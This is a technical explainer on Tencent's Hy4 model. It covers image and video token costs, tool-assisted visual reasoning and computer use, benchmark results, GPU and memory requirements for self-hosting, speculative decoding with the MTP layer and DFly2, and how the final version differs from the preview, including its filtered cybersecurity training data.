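Most of the computation for reading an image also happens in the backbone. A full-HD screenshot (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) has 8,160 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Excluding the comparisons between patches, the vision transformer performs about 1.23 billion multiplications per patch, or 10 trillion in total. If the adapter merges every four patches into one token, the backbone receives 2,040 tokens and performs 49 billion multiplications per token, or 100 trillion in total.

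### How many tokens a picture takes

The number of tokens depends on the picture's width W and height H after any resizing, the patch size p, and the number of patches m that the model merges in each direction:

tokens = (W ÷ pm) × (H ÷ pm), with both results rounded up

Local Model Watch's specification list for Hy4 omits the patch size, the patch merge size, the resolution limits and the rate at which the model samples video frames. Readers can find these in the model's repository. The patch and merge sizes are normally in the vision section of the configuration file, under names such as "patch_size" and "spatial_merge_size", and the resolution limits and sampling rate are usually in a separate preprocessor file.

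The counts below are therefore examples, not specifications of Hy4. They are for a full-HD screenshot and a 20-second video at 1,280 × 720 pixels. The software samples the video at two frames per second, which gives 40 frames. The last row uses the patch size and resolution given in the name of Hy4 flash's original encoder.

| Assumed settings | Screenshot | 20-second video |
|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches, no merging | 8,160 | 144,000 |
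| 14-pixel patches, merged 2 × 2 | 2,691 | 47,840 |
| 16-pixel patches, merged 2 × 2 | 2,040 | 36,800 |
| Everything resized to 512 × 512, 16-pixel patches, merged 2 × 2 | 256 | 10,240 |

In the third row, for example, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The screenshot is 60 tokens wide and 34 high, for a total of 2,040 tokens. Each video frame is 40 tokens wide and 23 high, or 920 tokens, so 40 frames take 36,800. Some models also merge pairs of consecutive frames, which would halve the video figures. Special tokens that mark the start and end of each image would add a few more.

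The screenshot token counts differ by a factor of 32 depending on the settings, which greatly affects cost and memory use. At 6 yuan per million input tokens, a screenshot of 2,040 tokens costs about 0.012 yuan. The 20-second video costs 0.22 yuan and takes up 3.5 GB of KV cache at two bytes per number. With the same settings, ten minutes of video would use 1,104,000 tokens, more than the context window holds. Software that accepts long videos therefore has to sample fewer frames or shrink them.

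Users of the online service can measure how many tokens an image takes by sending the same short question with and without the image and comparing the input tokens on the bill. If they repeat this with larger versions of the image, the count stops rising at the size where the service starts to shrink images. For video, comparing clips of 10, 20 and 40 seconds shows how many tokens each additional second takes. The results may apply only to that host.

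Image tokens also count towards the 2,048 tokens that attention can read at a time, unless Hy4 treats them specially. A screenshot of 2,040 tokens would almost reach that limit. To compare two such screenshots in detail, the model would have to select parts of each or spread the work over several layers.

### When vision entered training

Tencent trained Hy4 on images before the end of pre-training. The specification list that includes the vision transformer comes from the card for Hy4-base, the model before any post-training. According to Local Model Watch, the benchmark table on the card for Hy4 flash's base model also has multimodal rows, so that model must already be able to process images. The site left those rows out of its copy of the table.

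It is unclear whether Tencent continued training the preview's backbone with images added or used images from the beginning in a separate run. Continued training seems more likely, because only 68 days passed between the two launches and the backbone has the same headline dimensions in both. *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Tencent substantially expanded both pre-training and post-training after the preview, which also suggests more training on an existing model. Tencent merged its multimodal and language-model departments only in July, about a month before the preview came out, according to a headline on Caixin's site.

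Comparing a few large matrices in the downloadable weights of Hy4-base and the preview would show whether one was trained starting from the other. Further training usually leaves a model's weights recognisably similar to the earlier ones, while two runs from different random starting points produce weights that do not resemble each other. The comparison would not show whether the preview's backbone, which had no way to receive images in Tencent's August release, had already been trained on them.

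The timing matters for three groups. Developers who fine-tune the base model can start from one that already handles images, without adding vision themselves. Anyone relying on the preview's text results should repeat the tests on Hy4, because further training on images and text changes the same backbone parameters that process text. Users with unusual images, such as engineering drawings or medical scans, have reason to test carefully if vision came late, since the model would have had less opportunity to learn from rare visual material. Still, developers have built many capable vision models by adding a vision transformer to a finished language model, so a late start isn't a defect in itself.

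### Reasoning about images with tools

Tencent says in its launch announcement that Hy4 combines vision, reasoning and tool calls to handle fine-grained image processing, complex chart analysis and mathematical visual reasoning. TechNode also lists documents and questions that involve several images.

Fine-grained tasks depend on small details, such as a serial number in a photograph of a machine. If the service shrinks the photograph from 3,840 to 1,920 pixels wide, digits that were 16 pixels high become 8 pixels high, and a single token may cover several of them. The model cannot recover the lost detail by reasoning for longer.

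A tool can recover it. The model writes a request to crop the area around the serial number, and the software cuts that area out of the original file, enlarges it and adds it to the conversation as a new image. If the area is 480 × 270 pixels, enlarging it four times makes the digits 64 pixels high. Only the first doubling, from 8 pixels back to the original 16, restores lost detail. The rest of the enlargement spreads the digits over more patches, which can also make them easier to read. With the settings in the third row of the table, the crop adds 2,040 tokens.

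This works only if the software gives the model such a tool and keeps the original file. Tencent's office assistant WorkBuddy can run code, which is enough to crop an image. A developer who sends a picture to the plain API has to supply the tool. Two people can therefore get different answers from Hy4 to the same question about the same picture, and a test score with tools isn't comparable to one without them.

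To read a chart, the model must convert positions into numbers. If the vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 over 400 pixels, each pixel represents 0.25 units and a token 32 pixels high covers 8 units. The model can read values more precisely than that because a token's vector can encode where an edge lies within the token, but bars of 61 and 63 differ in height by only 8 pixels. If the values are printed on the chart, the model can read them as text, which is much easier. For important figures, it is safer to give the model the underlying data or have it measure the bars with code.

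In visual math problems, some of the information appears only in the drawing. A geometry question might ask for an angle without stating which lines meet or which sides are equal. The model has to extract those facts from the drawing first, and if it misreads them, it can produce a long, consistent solution that is wrong. Asking Hy4 to list what it sees in the diagram before solving the problem makes such misreadings easier to spot.

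### Computer use

Computer use applies image input to the screen. APPSO describes how it works in WorkBuddy: Hy4 looks at the screen, finds buttons and menus, moves the mouse, clicks, scrolls or types, and continues according to what changes. The software and the model divide the work as follows:

1. The software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the goal and the record of earlier steps.
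2. The model reasons about what is on the screen and what to do next.
3. It writes an action as text, such as a click at a given position.
4. The software carries out the action, waits for the screen to respond and takes a new screenshot.

The loop ends when the model outputs a signal that it has finished or the software reaches a step limit. The model receives only screenshots, so it can miss a message that appears and disappears between them. If the software takes a screenshot before the screen updates, the model may click a button again even though the first click worked.

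Resizing can cause errors here too. If the agent software shrinks a screen of 2,560 × 1,440 pixels to half its width and height, it has to convert a click at (412, 305) in the image to (824, 610) on the screen. If the host then shrinks the image again without reporting it, the clicks may land in the wrong place. A button 24 pixels high on the original screen is 12 pixels high in the half-size image, less than one 16-pixel patch.

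Each step of a long task adds a screenshot, which takes 2,040 tokens, and another 500 tokens for the reasoning and action. At that rate, 100 steps take 254,000 tokens, and the context window is full after about 410 steps. Agent software can delete old screenshots to make room, but everything after a deleted image then loses the discount for cached input. Deleting many screenshots at once, at long intervals, loses the discount less often than deleting one at every step.

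Hy4 can also work through the command line, where it writes commands and reads the results as text. This is usually better when a program supports it. For example, one command can rename 200 files, which would take hundreds of clicks with a mouse, each with a chance of error. The graphical interface is necessary for programs that have no commands and for checking how a result looks. TechNode reports that Hy4 supports workflows that combine the command line and the graphical interface.

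Tencent trained Hy4 specifically on the 3D modelling program Blender and on CAD software. 凤凰网 also lists the game engines Unreal Engine, Unity and Godot, and says the model can carry out tasks across several applications. Blender suits a combined approach because users can control it with both Python scripts and the mouse.

APPSO asked Hy4 to model Singapore as a garden city in Blender. Hy4 identified the installed version of Blender, checked that the computer was powerful enough and then used scripts to build the scene. It delivered a Blender file of the Marina Bay area with about 4,550 objects, in which APPSO found little to criticise. The test is good evidence that Hy4 can write Blender scripts, but it provides little evidence of how accurately Hy4 clicks on menus.

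### Test results

The launch announcement describes Hy4's visual and computer-use abilities but gives no scores for them. Reports by TechNode, Dotson and Radar Digital don't give any either. Tencent's research page and the model card may include scores, but these would be the company's own measurements unless it names an outside tester.

Tencent reported an average score of 83.18 and a pass rate of 96.15% for Hy4 on office work in WorkBuddy. Hy4 came first in nine of twelve scenarios, in a comparison limited to the mainland Chinese market. The announcement doesn't separate tasks that need images or screen control from those that need only text and files, so the result can't be used as a vision or computer-use benchmark.

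The most useful standard test for computer use is *OSWorld*, from the University of Hong Kong, Salesforce Research and two other universities. It gives a model 369 tasks in real applications on a virtual computer. A script checks the outcome, such as whether a file has the right contents, so the model doesn't have to follow a fixed sequence of clicks. In July 2025, the researchers corrected faulty tasks that users had reported and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has much longer tasks. Scores from different versions are not comparable.

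Three months before Hy4's launch, Intelligence-Indeed Agent led Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), completing 90.2% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% in one run with up to 100 steps per task. With 369 tasks, a score at that level typically varies by about two percentage points by chance, so small differences between models mean little.

The leaderboard also records which tools each system could use. Claude Fable 5's result is in a category for models that work through the graphical interface, without code or the accessibility tree (a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen). Hy4 is designed to combine the graphical interface with the command line. If it were tested that way, its score would need to be compared with those of systems also allowed to use both.

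The only outside benchmark result for Hy4 that bears on computer use is limited to the command line. Radar Digital reported that Vals AI, an independent testing company, measured 39.39% on terminal tasks for Hy4 and 8.08% for the preview. These percentages match 39 and 8 successes in 99 attempts. With that many attempts, Hy4's score could easily be off by five points in either direction, but the gap between the two models is too large to attribute to chance.

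Hy4 scored 59.35% on the broader Vals Index of practical tasks, placing 13th of 33 models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 were the only open-weight models ahead of it. The index is not a vision test, so it doesn't show how these models compare on images.

### What APPSO's trials found

APPSO tried image and video input on several creative tasks in WorkBuddy. Hy4 turned a photograph of a room into a miniature version to explore in a web browser. It also recognised the type of game in a recording of the mobile game *Honor of Kings*, along with features including the view from above, the virtual joystick and the towers that players destroy. It then produced a small playable version in about 30 minutes.

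These trials show that Hy4 can turn visual material into working software, but they don't measure how accurately it interprets that material. *Honor of Kings* is one of China's best-known games and belongs to Tencent, so the model could have filled in much of it from its training data, as with the *Three-Body* novels. An unpublished game with unusual rules would be a stronger test. The article also describes Hy4 as analysing video frame by frame, but the model could have received either the video itself or still images extracted by WorkBuddy.

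The weaker results mostly fell short in appearance and completeness. In a bottle-shooting game, the glass broke and the scoring worked, but APPSO found that the scene didn't feel enough like a game and sent a reference video to improve it. Hy4 also copied the flight-tracking app Flighty using a reverse-engineering tool. The copy reproduced the app's functions, but the interface looked obviously AI-made. A second attempt looked much better but still had errors, including in flight data and maps that depend on outside services.

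APPSO also reports that Hy4 can take screenshots of its own work, examine them and make corrections. This is useful for web pages and 3D scenes, because code can run without an error message and still put a button off the edge of the screen. The Flighty copy shows the method's limits, since the model still has to judge whether a design looks good, and a screenshot can't show whether a flight's arrival time is correct.

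The article gives no failure rate and no comparison with other models on the same visual tasks. Readers who need Hy4 for charts or documents can learn more by running a small test themselves. Charts drawn from random numbers work well because the correct values are known and cannot have been in the training data. Drawing each chart at two sizes, with and without printed values, shows whether errors come from resolution, reading the axes or the reasoning afterwards.

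## Running the model

Even the smaller FP8 version of Hy4 needs a server with several of the largest AI chips. Most of the detailed instructions published so far are for the preview, whose backbone is the same size, so this section works through the calculations for the preview first and then repeats the important ones for Hy4.

### Hosted service or own hardware

An analysis by IntuitionLabs lists two hosted services for the preview, Tencent Cloud's TokenHub and OpenRouter, at $0.834 per million input tokens and $2.501 per million output tokens. If renting a suitable eight-GPU server costs $40 an hour, it has to generate 16 million tokens an hour, or about 4,400 a second, to match the hosted output price. At 100 tokens a second per user, that requires about 44 users generating text simultaneously around the clock. Including the hosted services' charges for input tokens lowers the break-even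 point, especially for agents, which process far more tokens than they generate.

For most users, cost is a weak reason to run Hy4 themselves. Better reasons are that they must keep documents on site, want to use a fine-tuned version, or need the model to stay exactly the same for years.

### BF16 or FP8

The preview has 780 billion parameters, including its MTP layer. In BF16, each parameter takes two bytes, for a total of 1,560 GB, which matches the download size Willison recorded. FP8 halves this to 780 GB, but the preview's FP8 files use MXFP8, a variant in which every 32 parameters share a one-byte scaling factor, which raises the total to about 804 GB.

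SGLang's guide lists the FP8 files at about 760 GB, and vLLM-Ascend lists a separate 8-bit version for Huawei chips at 762 GB. But 780 billion one-byte parameters take up at least 780 GB, so both figures are probably in gibibytes, which are 7% larger than gigabytes. The FP8 files would then take up about 816 GB, and a few parts are presumably still in BF16.

Hy4's backbone, vision transformer and DFly2 have 774.5 billion parameters in total. They take up 1,549 GB in BF16 and, if Tencent used the same format again, about 799 GB in MXFP8. That is slightly less than the preview takes up.

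FP8 is also faster on some hardware. On AMD's MI325X, vLLM compared keeping the experts in MXFP8 with converting them to BF16 while loading. With MXFP8, the weights took 109 GiB per GPU instead of 196 GiB, and output throughput was 13–23% higher with inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The GSM8K score didn't change, but this doesn't show that FP8 preserves accuracy, because both runs started from the same FP8 files and converting them to BF16 can't restore lost precision.

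### How many GPUs

vLLM's recipe for the preview lists eight B300 or sixteen B200 GPUs. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, so eight have 1,536 GB, which is 24 GB too little for the BF16 weights alone. A B300 has 288 GB, and eight have 2,304 GB. Hy4 in BF16 is 13 GB too large for eight B200s, so the same GPU counts should apply.

Besides its share of the weights, each GPU needs room for its own copy of the KV cache, about 95 KB per token, and some working memory. The table is based on the preview's sizes of 1,560 GB and 816 GB and an assumed even split of the weights. The last column gives the context window suggested in SGLang's guide.

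| Setup | Weights per GPU | Left per GPU | Suggested window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × H200 (141 GB), BF16 | 98 GB | 43 GB | 131,072 |
| 16 × B200 (192 GB), BF16 | 98 GB | 94 GB | 262,144 |
| 8 × B200, FP8 | 102 GB | 90 GB | 262,144 |
| 8 × B300 (288 GB), BF16 | 195 GB | 93 GB | 262,144 |
| 4 × B300, FP8 | 204 GB | 84 GB | 262,144 |
| 8 × B300, FP8 | 102 GB | 186 GB | – |

A full million-token window takes 100 GB of cache at two bytes per number, and only the last setup, eight 288 GB chips with the FP8 files, has room for it. The alternative is to store the cache in FP8 too.

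Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory, enough for the FP8 weights, but SGLang can run the preview's MXFP8 files only on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, so H200 owners have to use BF16 on 16 GPUs. A single Huawei machine with 16 chips can load the 8-bit version but has room for only about 1,000 tokens of context.

### Starting a server

vLLM and SGLang use different names for the same settings. These are the main ones for the preview on eight NVIDIA GPUs:

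| Purpose | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Split the model across eight GPUs | `--tensor-parallel-size 8` | `--tp-size 8` |
| Limit the context window | `--max-model-len` | `--context-length` |
| Select sparse attention | `--attention-backend FLASHMLA_SPARSE` | automatic |
| Separate reasoning from the answer | `--reasoning-parser hy_v4` | `--reasoning-parser auto` |
| Recognise tool calls | `--tool-call-parser hy_v4` and `--enable-auto-tool-choice` | `--tool-call-parser auto` |
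| Draft three tokens at a time | `--speculative-config`, with method "mtp" | `--speculative-algorithm NEXTN` and `--speculative-num-steps 3` |

According to TechNode, Tencent's GitHub page has separate instructions for running Hy4 on both programs. Users should take the commands from there, because the preview's software accepts only text and its drafting settings refer to the MTP layer. The preview's server takes about 20 minutes to load on two Huawei machines.

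### Speculative decoding

Normally, the model needs one full pass through its layers for every token it generates. Speculative decoding gets several tokens out of one pass:

1. A small, fast network, the drafter, proposes the next k tokens.
2. The full model processes all k in a single pass and computes its own probabilities at each position.
3. The software checks the drafts from left to right. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it.
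4. The full model supplies one more token, either a replacement for the rejected one or, if all the drafts passed, the token that follows them.

Each pass therefore produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens.

The check is designed so that drafting doesn't change the output's probabilities. Suppose the full model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the drafter gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The drafter proposes "cat" too often, so the software always accepts "dog" but accepts "cat" only 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the time, and outputs "dog" when it rejects "cat". "Cat" then appears with a probability of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as it would without the drafter. The overall chance of acceptance is the overlap between the two distributions, here 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

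If every draft has the same chance a of acceptance, the second counts only when the first passes, the third only when both do, and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass is:

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 80% and three drafted tokens, that is (1 − 0.4096) / 0.2 = 2.95.

| Acceptance rate | 1 drafted | 3 drafted | 5 drafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.60 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
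| 70% | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.94 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.69 |
| 90% | 1.90 | 3.44 | 4.69 |

Long drafts are worthwhile only when the drafter's tokens are very likely to be accepted. If each token has a 60% chance of acceptance, drafting five tokens instead of three adds only 0.2 tokens per pass.

The speed-up is smaller than these numbers because drafting takes time and checking several tokens takes longer than generating one. In a mixture of experts, each token may need different experts. If the preview's experts were picked at random, a pass over four tokens would load about 115 billion parameters instead of 49 billion. In practice, tokens share more experts than this, but the speed-up for a single user will still be less than 2.95 times.

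When the GPUs are already busy serving many users, each rejected draft takes up computation that another request could have used. SGLang's guide therefore enables drafting for fast replies to a single user and disables it for large batch jobs.

### The preview's MTP layer

The preview's drafter is its multi-token-prediction layer. *AngelSpec* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent's earlier model Hy3 uses such a layer. In Hy3, a matrix merges the backbone's last vector with the embedding of the newest token, and one transformer layer processes the result. The model's normal output table then turns that layer's output into a prediction. To draft a second token, the software runs the multi-token-prediction layer again on its first prediction.

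The published active parameter count fits this description. If the merging matrix turns two vectors of 6,144 numbers into one, it has 75 million parameters. Adding the layer's attention and nine experts gives 0.68 billion, close to Tencent's figure of 0.7 billion.

The second and third drafts fail much more often than the first because Tencent originally trained Hy3's layer to make one prediction from correct text, but in use it has to build on its own predictions. With acceptance rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, three drafts give 1 + 0.8 + 0.56 + 0.34 = 2.70 tokens per pass, compared with 2.95 at a constant 80%. *AngelSpec* describes how to fix this by training the layer on its own predictions. Tencent's model card doesn't specify whether the preview's layer was trained this way.

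### DFly2

DFly2 is a newer drafter from Tencent that proposes a whole block of tokens at once. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源草稿模型DFly2* (2026) reports that DFly2's weights come with both Hy4 and Hy4 flash. This confirms that the 3.3-billion-parameter module in Hy4's specifications is for speculative decoding.

A drafter needs to know the context, and most drafters keep their own KV cache for it. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *DFly2*, avoid this by reusing work that a model with sparse attention has already done. In their tests, one step goes as follows:

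1. The input is the last confirmed token followed by five empty slots. DFly2 combines the confirmed token's vector with the full model's final vector for the previous position.
2. Three draft layers process all the slots together. Each is paired with one layer of the full model and reads that layer's KV cache, but only at the positions the layer's indexer has just selected. For Hy4 flash, that is 2,048 positions, however long the text is.
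3. A small correction step goes through the slots in order and adjusts each one to the token drafted before it. Without this step, the slots would be guesses made independently of one another.
4. The full model checks the five drafts in one pass.

The indexers made their selection for an earlier token, so it could be out of date by the end of the block. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Liu and colleagues found that the selection still covered almost 90% of what the later tokens would have selected, measured by index score. An equally sized window of the most recent tokens covered less than 20%.

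The next table shows the reported results for Hy4 flash on eight NVIDIA H20 GPUs, with one request at a time. The speed-ups compare DFly2 with generation without a drafter. The last column includes the time to read the prompt.

| Workload | Tokens per pass | Generation speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3.96 | 3.34 | 3.19 |
| Long documents | 3.63 | 3.06 | 2.12 |
| Agent tasks | 4.11 | 3.41 | 1.67 |
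| AgentLongBench only | 5.41 | 4.55 | 1.35 |

By the formula above, 3.96 tokens per pass corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 83%. The ratio of the first two columns shows that a round of drafting and checking takes only about 1.2 times as long as an ordinary pass.

Tencent announced a speed-up of up to 4.2 times on AgentLongBench, slightly below the paper's figure. PyTorchKR's *DFly2* (2026), a careful Korean summary of the paper, points out that this speed-up covers only generation. DFly2 doesn't speed up reading the prompt. The two speed-ups in the last row imply that reading took about two thirds of the total time before drafting was switched on, so even an infinitely fast drafter could not have made the whole task more than about 1.5 times as fast.

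DFly2 produced 4% more tokens per pass than DSpark on general tasks, 13% more on long documents and 30% more on agent tasks. DSpark is a drafter from DeepSeek that reads only a recent window. Tencent trained both drafters on the same data, which makes the comparison fairer, but Tencent has an interest in the result. The paper doesn't compare DFly2 with an MTP layer. The closest evidence is for DFlash, an older block drafter. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) reports that DFlash, running with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, reached 1.5 times the throughput of that model's MTP layer on a programming test with one request at a time.

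None of these results are for Hy4 itself, and they may not apply to it. The drafters in the paper have 6 to 14 billion parameters, so Hy4's 3.3-billion-parameter module must have a different layout and may predict tokens less accurately. The memory saving is also smaller. A separate cache for three draft layers would add 20% to Hy4 flash's cache but, by the same arithmetic, under 4% to Hy4's, because Hy4 stores entries for all 78 layers.

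DFly2 has probably replaced the MTP layer in Hy4. The preview's specifications explicitly exclude the MTP layer, while Hy4's explicitly exclude DFly2 and the vision parts instead. However, Hy4 flash seems to have both, since it comes with DFly2 and a test listed in RigBase's *Hy4 Flash VRAM & GPU requirements* ran it with MTP drafting. Users can check whether Hy4 still has an MTP layer by searching the index of its weight files for names containing "mtp_layers", the layer's name in the preview.

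Software support is a more immediate problem. Tencent has released DFly2 drafters for three models, but PyTorchKR noted on 29 November that the drafters' model cards still listed vLLM support as in preparation. Anyone planning capacity for Hy4 should first confirm that drafting works in their version of vLLM or SGLang, because without it the model generates answers of the same quality more slowly.

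### Reasoning on or off

The preview's reasoning effort is set to "high" by default. To switch it to "no_think", a request has to pass `reasoning_effort` with that value inside `chat_template_kwargs`. According to the template that Willison examined, other common values, such as "low" or "medium", cause an error, as does an explicit empty value.

The reasoning setting can affect speed more than the choice of drafter. In vLLM-Ascend's example, the preview used 176 tokens to answer "Who are you?", and all but about a dozen were reasoning. For a short factual question or simple reformatting, "no_think" may be ten times as fast. Tencent recommends "high" for mathematics, programming and agent work, though the preview often reasons longer than necessary.

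Hy4 may have other levels. The template in its repository lists them, and if Tencent kept the preview's error message, a request with an invalid value will return an error listing the accepted ones.

### Measured speeds and smaller versions

Hy4 flash generated over 150 tokens a second in Tencent's own tests, 凤凰网 reported. Hy4 has four times as many active parameters and will be slower on the same hardware. Without drafting, the maximum speed for a single user is roughly the chips' memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active parameters. A machine that reads 800 GB a second could generate at most 16 tokens a second from the FP8 files, because each token requires reading 49 GB.

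Compressed versions with fewer bits per parameter raise this limit and need less memory. AngelSlim and qtum have published such versions of the preview in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. RigBase counts a common four-bit format as 4.89 bits per parameter on average. At that rate, Hy4's backbone would take 471 GB, which is still too much for almost every desktop computer. The same 800 GB a second would then allow up to 27 tokens a second.

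Labels such as "Q4" are a poor guide to a model's real size. RigBase estimates 135 GB for Hy4 flash at four bits, but AngelSlim's three-bit file takes 155 GB, presumably because it stores the large Engram table at higher precision. The file size listed on the download page is more reliable.

Little public evidence shows how much quality Hy4 loses when quantized to four bits or fewer. Losses from quantization are often small in casual conversation and larger in long calculations, where one wrong token can make every later step wrong. A fair test is to run the same difficult tasks on the quantized model and a hosted full-precision version, with identical reasoning settings.

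Hy4 flash is more practical for people without a server. TechNode's *Tencent brings Hy4 flash to desktop computers with quantized model release* (2026) reports that Tencent released GGUF versions of it for desktop computers. The fastest result on RigBase's list is 50 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max with 128 GB of memory, using the three-bit version, MTP drafting and a context of about 4,000 tokens. The same computer ran at 37 tokens a second without drafting and with 48,000 tokens of context.

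### Common faults

Most of these faults come from the preview's guides. The ones that depend on memory, parsers and attention should apply to Hy4 as well.

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The server runs out of memory while loading | The weights don't fit | Use FP8 or more GPUs |
| The weights load, but the server stops before accepting requests | The cache for the default million-token window doesn't fit | Set a limit of 262,144 tokens or less |
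| The answer begins with the model's reasoning and contains a stray closing marker | No reasoning parser, or one for another model | Set the parser from the table of settings |
| Tool calls appear as ordinary text | Missing or wrong tool-call parser | Set both parsers |
| The answer is empty or stops early | Reasoning used up the output limit | Raise the limit or use "no_think" |
| An error about the attention backend or a missing kernel at startup | The chip or software version doesn't support sparse attention or MXFP8 | Use the official container image, or BF16 on an H200 |
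| The server rejects a request that exactly fills the window | SGLang reserves four tokens for drafting | Shorten the prompt or output limit by four tokens |
| Long prompts fail after 30 seconds | The client stops waiting before the model has read the prompt | Raise the client's timeout to 300 seconds |

The parser fault is easy to overlook because the server seems to work. The start command in vLLM-Ascend's guide sets no reasoning parser, and the guide's "expected result" includes a paragraph of reasoning before the one-sentence answer. The preview's markers also have an unusual suffix, so a parser written for another model may not recognise them.

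An attention fault can be harder to notice. Software that doesn't support sparse attention usually stops with an error, but software that runs and ignores the attention sinks gives slightly wrong answers without warning. After changing the backend or the software version, users can check for this by rerunning a few long prompts at temperature 0 and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Small differences in wording are normal, but a clear drop in accuracy suggests a fault in the attention code.

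## What changed from the preview to the final version

The preview and final versions of Hy4 share every backbone dimension that Tencent has published for both. They differ in the parts around the backbone and in the backbone's parameter values, which further training changed.

### The two versions compared

All the preview's values in the table except the price come from Tencent's model card for that version. "Card" in the last column means the Hy4-base model card, as Local Model Watch reproduces it.

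| Group | Item | Hy4 preview | Hy4 | Source for Hy4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Total parameters, backbone | 770 billion | 770 billion | Card |
| Unchanged | Active parameters per text token | 49 billion | 49 billion | Card |
| Unchanged | Layers | 78 (1 dense, 77 with experts) | 78 (1 dense, 77 with experts) | Card |
| Unchanged | Vector length | 6,144 | 6,144 | Card |
| Unchanged | Vocabulary | 120,832 tokens | 120,832 tokens | Card |
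| Unchanged | Attention | Gated DSA with IndexCache | Gated DSA with IndexCache | Card |
| Unchanged | Context window | 1M | 1,048,576 tokens | Card |
| Unchanged | Price per million tokens, input and output | 6 and 18 yuan | 6 and 18 yuan | Press reports |
| Added | Image and video input | None | Vision transformer (1.23 billion parameters) and adapter | Card |
| Added | Control of graphical interfaces | No | Yes | Launch announcement |
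| Added or replaced | Drafting module | MTP layer, 10 billion parameters | DFly2, 3.3 billion parameters | Card |
| Added | Base model for download | No | Yes | Card |
| Added | System card | None on the model card | Published on 20 November | Press reports |
| Unconfirmed | Experts per layer | 256 routed (8 active), 1 shared | Not listed | – |
| Unconfirmed | Attention heads | 64 | Not listed | – |
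| Unconfirmed | Links between layers | iHC with four streams | Not listed | – |
| Unconfirmed | Licence | Apache 2.0 | Reports conflict | – |
| Undisclosed | Training tokens | No figure | No figure | – |
| Undisclosed | Weights at the start of training | – | Not stated | – |

The unlisted architecture details probably stayed the same, and the configuration file in Hy4's repository should settle them.

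Control of graphical interfaces is new in the final version. Tencent's launch announcement also presents command-line use as new, but outside testers had already run the preview on command-line tasks.

The system card is also a bigger change than Tencent suggests. According to 凤凰网, the company says that publishing safety information with a model continues its existing practice, but the preview's model card has no safety section and no link to a safety report.

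### More training at the same size

Tencent says it expanded pre-training and post-training after the preview. *腾讯混元发布Hy4大模型* (2026), a launch notice on the Chinese business news site 每经网, reports that both the data and the scale of training grew. The additional training changes the values of the model's parameters without making the model larger.

Each additional trillion training tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²³ operations. The backbone needs roughly 98 billion operations to process a token. Training on that token takes about three times as many, or 294 billion, because calculating the corrections to the model's weights takes about twice as many operations as the prediction itself.

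Tencent has not said how much pre-training or post-training it added for the final version, and it has published no token count for either version. In August, it said only that the preview's data volume had grown significantly. More pre-training could mean new text, repeated passes over the best existing text, longer documents, or images and video. More post-training usually means more example tasks and more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

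Tencent has disclosed more about the kinds of data it used. For finance, it trained Hy4 on thousands of specialised workspaces and tens of thousands of tasks based on real work. Besides the special training in Blender and CAD, it worked with developers from its games division. The preview's training data already included material from Tencent's experts in software, games, finance and security, so some of this may extend earlier work.

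Tencent's announcement doesn't say whether Hy4 started from the preview's weights. The preview's model card calls it "an early version of Hy4" with room for improvement in both pre-training and post-training, which suggests one continuous project. If so, Tencent probably resumed training from the preview's unreleased base model, or from an earlier point in the same run, because further pre-training tends to damage what an instruct model learned in post-training.

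Continued training from the preview is a simpler explanation for the final version than a new run from random weights, but the 68 days between the launches are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Training from random weights on 30 trillion tokens would take 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 68 days on 5,000 chips each performing 300 trillion useful operations a second. These figures are hypothetical, but a company of Tencent's size could afford such a run. Post-training would have taken more time, but Tencent could have started the run before August.

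According to the launch material, Hy4 worked with Tencent's research agent Hyra 2.0 to raise the training throughput of smaller internal models with the same architecture by 20.1%. That would cut the time needed for a fixed amount of training by about 17%. The result is an example of what Hy4 can do and doesn't explain how Tencent trained Hy4 itself.

### The limits on cybersecurity data

Tencent's most specific disclosure about the training data concerns what it removed. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) names three excluded subjects:

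- exploit development, which means writing programs that use a flaw to attack a system
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code
- penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with permission to find its weaknesses

Tencent kept what it considers defensive material. The team included only data on repairing vulnerabilities and writing proofs of concept, according to an article on 凤凰网 in which 陈骏达, a journalist at the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, summarised the company's launch blog. A proof of concept is a short program that triggers a flaw to show that it is real. Writing one is often the first step towards an exploit, so the two are hard to separate.

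The filter's effect depends partly on where Hy4's weights came from, because removing offensive material from new data does not remove what a model has already learned. The preview's card mentions security experts among the people who helped with its data, but no filter. If Hy4 continues from the preview, it could have inherited knowledge that Tencent later decided to leave out. It is also unclear whether the filter covered the general pre-training text or only specialised security data.

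General programming ability also carries over to security work. In APPSO's trials, Hy4 copied an app with the help of a reverse-engineering tool. This was not an attack, but it shows that Hy4 can still use such tools despite the filter. Because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can train Hy4 on the material that was filtered out. The filter has some value because it makes misuse less convenient, but it won't stop a well-equipped attacker.

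### The system card and known risks

Neither 凤凰网 nor TechNode reported any results or named any risks from the system card, so the account from the launch is still the most detailed public description of Tencent's findings.

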